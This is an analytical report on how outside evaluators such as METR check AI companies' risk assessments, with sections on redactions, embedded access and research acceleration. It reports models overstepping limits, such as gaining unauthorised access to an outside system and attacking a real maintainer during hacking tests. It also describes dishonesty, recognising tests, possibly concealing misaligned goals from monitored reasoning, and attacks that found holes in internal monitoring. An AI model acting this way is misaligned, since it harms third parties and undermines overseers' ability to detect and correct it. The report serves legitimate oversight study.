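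For example, suppose safety runs from 0 to 1, every value is equally likely, and a company wants readers to think its system is 0.1 safer than it is. The company can then credibly convey at most two grades, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Readers would estimate safety at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the lower grade and 0.65 for the higher. A company whose system was exactly 0.3 would want readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it would have no preference between the grades. A company slightly above 0.3 would prefer the higher grade and one slightly below would prefer the lower, so both would report truthfully. A company that wanted to exaggerate by only 0.05 could convey three grades. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers would learn nothing from what it said.

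A company therefore can't make its judgement more informative just by adding finer grades of risk. It has to give readers something to check, or have less to gain from misleading them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts theories like Sobel and Crawford's with those in which a sender can withhold information but not lie. Many AI safety claims fall between the two, because a company could lie but would risk exposure by an employee or an outside assessor. Faking a test score that someone else can reproduce is usually riskier than describing a system in misleading words.

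Grossman suggests warranties for claims that are too expensive to check. A lawyer who charges $1,000 for losing a case and $10,000 for winning it doesn't need to prove her skill in advance. An AI company could similarly promise compensation if its product failed. Such a promise would work best for failures that a customer can observe and trace to the product. It would be less convincing for a catastrophe whose costs exceeded the company's assets.

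### What a certificate reveals

An outside certifier can check what buyers cannot, but may publish very little of what it learns. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) analyses markets in which a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. The certifier can still collect a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

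Nonprofit and government assessors of AI do not try to maximise profit, so the theory does not fit them perfectly. But there are few of them, so they face little competition that could push them to disclose more.

Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that a missing certificate suggests the seller has something to hide if sellers normally commission the certification, but buyers learn nothing from its absence if they normally commission it. AI developers usually decide whether an assessment with inside access takes place, so the absence of one is a warning, though a mild one because a developer may have wanted an assessment but found no qualified body with time to do it.

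More certifiers do not always help, because a company can choose which reports to publish. Suppose it commissions three outsiders, each with d = 0.4, s = 0.05 and independent errors, and publishes one reassuring report. If the system has a serious problem, the chance that at least one of the three will miss it or fail to report it is about 95%. The published report would lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem only from 20% to 19%. If the company had to publish all three reports and all were reassuring, that estimate would fall to about 6%. Dranove and Jin explain that such selection can bias the ratings buyers see even when every certifier is unbiased. It is therefore worth asking a company how many assessments it commissioned and whether it published them all.

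## What have outsiders found when they checked companies' own accounts?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed five risk assessments that Anthropic had written about its own models. Each time, METR saw material Anthropic had not published and gave separate opinions on the company's conclusion and its argument. METR accepted all five conclusions about the level of risk but came to think some of the arguments were inadequate.

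### The pilot report on sabotage

In the pilot report of October 2025, Bowman and colleagues assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine routes to such an outcome, including a model poisoning the training data of later models and a model copying itself out of the company's control. They also claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

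For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its internal team's review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. It also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 stayed below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind METR's analysis and asked whether the company could confirm each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had seen the model perform badly on purpose during training, and whether there was any known reason to think the model's written reasoning looked more innocent than it was.

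Anthropic first wrote that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model not to write down bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic had access to its training records all along but did not look closely enough until METR asked.

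METR also tried to check whether Anthropic was answering candidly. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to compare their beliefs with those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had completed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good for catching misreporting, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training from one model to the next.

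METR agreed that the risk was very low, and agreed about each of the nine routes separately. It listed three significant issues and nine minor ones but thought none of them affected the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic addressed by revising its report.

The main disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would struggle to conceal a dangerous goal, because it would have to work out how to do so without reasoning in words. METR replied that a model might not need a plan, because it could learn in training to leave misaligned goals out of its reasoning, as it learns other habits. It could learn to recognise tests in the same way. Anthropic's tests would then be weaker evidence than the company claimed. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because its abilities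 were so limited.

METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers. It thought this would add credibility to the company's statements that it had found nothing concerning.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again called it very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its internal team's review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

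METR accepted the overall conclusion but was less sure of the reasoning behind it than it had been in 2025. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR rated its agreement with this claim "uncertain", though it had mostly agreed with a similar claim about Opus 4. It objected that the model might have recognised the tests, and it knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had offered little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence was a small employee survey, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

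Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's objections and raised new doubts. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for tasks that rewarded seeking power. It told METR more about this work, including that the scan had failed for 4% of environments and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

A separate test measured how well the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models, but Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Information about changes in training also made METR doubt that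 the good behaviour of Opus 4.5, the previous version, was strong evidence about Opus 4.6. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made these adjustments.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time about an incident during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking evaluation.

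Anthropic discovered the January incident only in August, while it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained the incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. METR's statement was accurate, because the January incident did not happen in public use. But the case shows that an absence of known incidents proves little, as METR had warned in 2025. It also shows that an outside check can be useful before the outsider has read anything, because the company has to gather its records first.

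On 3 March, Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its report, which METR (2026) reviewed in a separate document. METR recommended that people read its review of the original version, so the company's revisions did not erase the earlier criticism.

### Automated research

METR's most severe verdict was on a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued in that section that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR reviewed the argument in May, using additional non-public material and some information from its previous review, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

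Much of the problem was the survey of how staff used the model, which METR wanted Anthropic to enlarge and reword. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results, an error that matters more when few people respond. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a route to catastrophe, because AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of that research.

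METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but it probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report did not adequately support it.

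Anthropic then prepared changes that resolved METR's complaint about presentation, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported. Correcting the survey summary was easy, but producing a better survey or a different kind of evidence would have taken new work.

### Misalignment in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic formalised its argument about misalignment more than its arguments about automated research or chemical and biological weapons. This gave reviewers clearer steps to examine.

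Anthropic divided the misalignment argument into eight claims. It began by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that severe, unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. Anthropic thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in certain contexts. It was less sure about unknown, pervasive misalignment, calling successful mitigation only "somewhat likely". The remaining claims covered the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment, models that someone had deliberately made misaligned, and whether Anthropic had considered the right threats.

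Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this section for METR in October. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. They did not have the deeper access that Anthropic later promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers made some minor changes in response to the company's comments during its publication review but did not change their conclusions.

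The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. This affects how long the verdict will hold, because limits on capability are likely to weaken as developers improve their systems, while good safeguards might still work on the next model.

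METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If those methods returned "low" for 80% of dangerous models, a "low" result in the earlier example of 1,000 systems would reduce the starting chance of danger only from 20% to about 17%.

The internal version also lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. The public report had a long appendix on how the company monitored its models' work, including a part on the limitations. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers of the public report could therefore have come away with too favourable an impression.

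### Public and private versions

In November METR reviewed another section of the August report, on risks from automated research. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive other internal data, because the review was part of a larger study of research acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then.

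Anthropic's public and private statements about the speed of its research differed in how much doubt they expressed. The public version was reassuring on this point, and the press repeated it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), an article for investors, reported in August that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, sets this beside what METR found in the private version:

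| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the speed-up | "not yet by a factor of 2" | A central estimate just below two |
| Statement about the doubt | A flat "not yet" | The estimate was more likely too high than too low, but exceeding two overall "seems plausible" |

According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

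The public statement was not false. Anthropic's central estimate was below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the estimate was 1.97, only 1.5% short of two, and nobody can measure a speed-up in research that precisely. A reader of the public version could reasonably have supposed that the figure was 1.3 or 1.5, and could not have known that Anthropic thought it might plausibly have passed two already. Anthropic reported its best guess but left out its uncertainty, which was more useful for judging how close the company was to a threshold.

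Readers also had to wait almost three months to learn of the difference, and they learned of it only because Anthropic had let an outsider see both versions and describe how they differed.

Anthropic's redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier reviews. For the pilot report, METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise some removed material on how far its models differed in ability, and Anthropic added a description of what METR had seen. For Opus 4.6, METR thought publishing the five redacted passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one with little downside. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should also have published information it had supplied in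 private correspondence, such as the flaws in the side-task experiments.

Readers can see that something is missing when a redaction is marked, but nothing alerts them when a company words a public sentence more confidently than the private version. An outsider who can compare the two versions is especially useful in that second case.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of the conclusions in METR's study of research acceleration matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's review had. After reading the study, which drew on newer models, she thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already,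 according to a quotation in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study.

### Two accounts of one incident

Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews mostly concern what models might do. After an incident in July 2026, an outside body and the company each investigated something a model had actually done, so their findings can be compared.

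The UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute reported the incident before Anthropic had assessed it. Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment of four other break-ins and said it planned to examine the transcripts later. Both organisations published fuller accounts in October.

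The institute and Anthropic agree that the model's conduct was serious. The institute called its account *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had an interest in playing the incident down, so its criticism of its own model is fairly convincing.

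The institute contributed experiments in which it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that the model treated the target as imaginary. When the institute separately asked about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. An assessor who had only asked the model questions might therefore have expected it to behave well.

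Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could come from better values, better recognition of tests, or both, so a buyer should not assume that the newer models would behave as well in real work.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on honesty in its account. It also reports that the model had internet access and that its cyber safeguards were off during the test. These details help readers judge how likely similar conduct would be in an ordinary product. They also draw attention to how the test was set up, which is convenient for the company that made the model.

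The institute had a stake in this case too. It usually has no product to defend, but here its own test had put outsiders at risk, and evidence that the model was at fault makes the test's design look less important. It also said that no harm had resulted, which serves both organisations. The two accounts are more useful together, because each organisation had a reason to notice what the other might prefer to leave out.

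### How often outsiders disagreed

In five reviews, METR never rejected Anthropic's overall rating of the risk. It objected to Anthropic's arguments and, in November, to a less prominent conclusion about a threshold.

| Subject and date of METR's review | Overall risk rating | Argument or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Agreed | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
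| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Agreed | Two major disagreements |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Agreed as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Agreed | Early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR found that Anthropic had failed to make an adequate case in two of the five reviews, although it thought the company was probably right about the risk both times. Readers who want only a verdict could conclude that Anthropic's ratings are reliable, but those who want to use its reports as evidence should be more worried, because a company can be right for reasons its report does not establish, and it may not be right next time.

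METR's agreement also depended less and less on Anthropic's evidence. In 2025 it thought the report's evidence was rigorous enough to support the conclusion. By March 2026 it relied partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had been in public use, in May on its own tests, and in October mainly on the models' limits. These were all reasonable grounds, but METR's tests become harder to design as models take on longer tasks, and the models' limits will not last indefinitely.

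Five reviews of one company by one assessor are a small and unusual sample. Companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, so a company that expected a damaging verdict could have declined. METR's reviews are therefore weak evidence about developers that have never submitted a report for outside review. METR has examined other companies' systems, for instance in its Frontier Risk Report on four developers, but there it was answering its own question about rogue AI agents.

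Publication terms may also have kept some disagreements off the record, since readers never see a review that a company has blocked. Other objections disappear for a better reason, because the company fixes its draft in response. Almost half of the issues in METR's 2025 review were fixed this way before publication, if the earlier and final totals are a fair guide. The published verdicts therefore make the original drafts look better than they were, even though the review process worked as it should.

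All five reviews also share METR's methods and blind spots. One METR researcher received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while working on the acceleration study. Another assessor might have given Anthropic more or less benefit of the doubt.

A vague risk rating is also easy to agree on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues in a personal capacity that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Two experts could both accept that a risk is "low" even if their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ tenfold. Cotra would prefer that outsiders produce and publish much more concrete evidence, rather than check companies' existing claims. Other scientists could then form their own views and tell which evaluators had done a good job.

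In all five reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low. The reviews therefore don't show whether METR would have recognised a highly dangerous model from the material Anthropic gave it, or whether Anthropic would have let it publish a finding of high risk. More reviews of the same kind might not show this either.

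## Has deeper access for outside evaluators resolved the conflict?

In 2026 METR began gathering its own evidence inside AI companies, instead of relying mainly on reports the companies had written. This gave it a better chance of noticing what a company had overlooked or left out. The change also made publication harder to negotiate, because the most informative evidence about a company is often what it especially wants to keep from competitors.

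### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was an early step toward deeper access. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as whole companies, without tying the work to a product release. It received access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and information about how fast the models were improving.

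METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Someone testing a public product can learn something about the first two, but opportunity depends on the company's internal monitoring and security. Some of METR's evidence about opportunity came from a separate exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

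METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR could therefore publish a conclusion that a company disliked, but it could not include supporting non-public facts that the company had not agreed to disclose.

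METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed interesting details that supported its main claims, and that its report did not always mention this. When a claim in the report seems thinly supported, a reader can't tell whether METR had little evidence or a company removed the details.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

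From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. According to the Singapore news outlet CNA, the researchers could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the nonprofits had not verified this.

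OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. This left readers worse off than they were with the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR could at least say that something important was missing.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details secret, since a full account of the weaknesses could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the monitoring. But a sentence acknowledging a redaction would rarely help either of them. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

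### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October METR publicly proposed terms for this kind of work. According to Reuters, developers would allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Privacy matters because an employee may be reluctant to contradict the official account in front of a manager, and timeliness matters because a finding about one model is less useful after the company has replaced it.

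Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The company is now developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, although Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review.
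- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access like that of an employee. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

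Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

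METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may then describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence of a failed safeguard without a good reason. This gives Anthropic an incentive to redact sparingly that OpenAI did not have in the summer pilot.

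The value of these terms depends on how narrow the excluded categories are. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives the same three examples of material the team cannot see, but Infobae reports that Anthropic also considers information about its training and computing power commercially sensitive. If the categories covered much of that information, METR could lose evidence central to judging how quickly the risks are growing. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap between valuable secrets and evidence of risk causes disputes between evaluators and companies.

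Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It says this expertise includes noticing when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. Its first tier of access doesn't give evaluators the freedom to publish, because they need permission. Anthropic also still chooses who enters each tier.

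### What OpenAI offered in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under a White House accord.

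The blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's arrangements with four outside groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

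Apollo's publication terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce, however, cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

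What employees tell Apollo is harder to publish, because Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. For example, an unapproved employee who knew that colleagues had rerun a test until the model passed could not discuss it with Apollo without OpenAI learning of the contact.

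Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

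METR had wanted a survey of misalignment that covered more than one training run. thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the organisations well chosen. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman's promise. Balesni may have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms fit his account.

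### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the most informative test of deep access so far. It examined how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If the effect is large, dangerous abilities could appear before companies or governments have prepared for them.

Four METR researchers worked on the question for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The project began before the embedded arrangement and had separate terms. METR's account of its access, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

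- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing power it used;
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to progress;
- the volume of code and the amount spent on running AI agents;
- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and documents about research that AI had done by itself;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

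Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met frequently with METR, collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR probably needed their help to understand the records, but this meant that Anthropic's staff influenced some of the evidence METR used. Anthropic also withheld information in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive subjects.

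METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest numerical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks models' benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

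The confidence interval concerns growth on the index, while METR's wider range is a judgement about a broader question. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate improvement in other work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further and that the index had sometimes understated real-world effects.

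METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A reader who saw only the poll would have greatly overestimated the overall effect.

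### What the access added

An outsider using public data could easily have missed the acceleration. thezvi notes that the released models alone could support the view that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had hardly changed. The unreleased models made that view much harder to defend. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training between July and October.

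Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had already reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had therefore not hidden the acceleration. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

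The internal data also changed METR's mind, which makes its assessment more informative than one that could not have overturned its expectations. In its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising because developers tend to get diminishing returns from research and depend on computing power. Other inputs would therefore have to grow remarkably fast. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, although some disagreement remained.

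### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

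The terms of the five projects differ most in how much they let readers learn about redactions:

| Project | What the company can remove | What evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Its own non-public information | METR noted only redactions that it considered highly relevant |
| OpenAI's summer pilot | Sensitive information in a broad summary | Nothing independently |
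| Acceleration assessment | Any non-public information | Whether there were redactions and how far the findings depended on them |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | What kind of material is missing and whether removing it was justified |
| Apollo's embedded work at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

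According to thezvi, the missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Readers can't find out what changed METR's mind, which would be especially useful for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

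Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

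The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of which methods had accelerated research would help rivals do the same. But Anthropic would have wanted to keep such methods secret even without any concern for safety, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. METR could judge whether a particular passage would help competitors, but readers can't check that judgement either.

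Anthropic allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion, but this is less persuasive as evidence of candour because the conclusion could also please investors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company's planned share sale was due later that month. A company that can improve its products twice as fast may attract shareholders even if it looks dangerous to safety researchers. A report that Anthropic's safeguards had failed would better test its willingness to let bad news out.

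METR wrote that the redactions would force the public to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment. Outsiders could not assess that evidence, compare it properly with other sources or draw their own conclusions.

### Trusting METR instead

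With the acceleration assessment, readers have to trust Anthropic less and METR more. They no longer have only Anthropic's statement that its research was "not yet" twice as fast, because METR, which has less stake in the answer, has examined the records. But they must trust METR to have interpreted ambiguous evidence well, and they still depend on Anthropic for accurate records and for its decisions about what to withhold from METR.

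In the earlier two-number model, deep access raised the chance that an outsider would notice the acceleration, and METR's freedom to publish its conclusions raised the chance that readers would hear about it. In that model, a noticed problem is a clear fact that someone either reports or doesn't. An estimate of "about two" from disputed evidence is less clear, because another competent team might have estimated 1.4 from the same data.

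Readers can't check the unpublished evidence themselves, so METR's ties to Anthropic matter more here than they otherwise would. METR disclosed that no employee held shares in Anthropic at the time. One of the report's authors did get a job offer from Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that METR has tightened its rules, and an employee who gets an offer from the company under assessment would now have to step aside.

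Later in November, OpenAI published research about its own rate of progress, with data that Mother Jones judged richer than the data in METR's public report on Anthropic. On a similar measure, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, although many of its staff used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The two results are compatible because they describe different companies. On this question, a company with an obvious interest in the answer published more evidence for readers to check than an outside evaluator was allowed to. OpenAI still chose which data to release, and outsiders couldn't tell from the release alone what it had left out.

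### Should the evidence itself be public?

Supporters of deep access argue that evaluators who see more can judge a company better. McCandlish called the acceleration assessment a good example of this. When Anthropic announced METR's embedded team, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* carried favourable comments from several people in the security industry. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security compared the change to letting reviewers see the working behind someone's homework as well as the answers.

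Ajeya Cotra accepts that outsiders need access but thinks their private judgement is not enough. In September, six weeks before her employer METR published the acceleration assessment, she argued in a personal capacity that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. An auditor's short verdict is useful when readers know which standard the auditor applied, but there are no settled standards for the risk of losing control of AI, or settled ways of measuring it. She wants investigators to work more like scientists, who develop hypotheses, look for evidence in several ways and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would then have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

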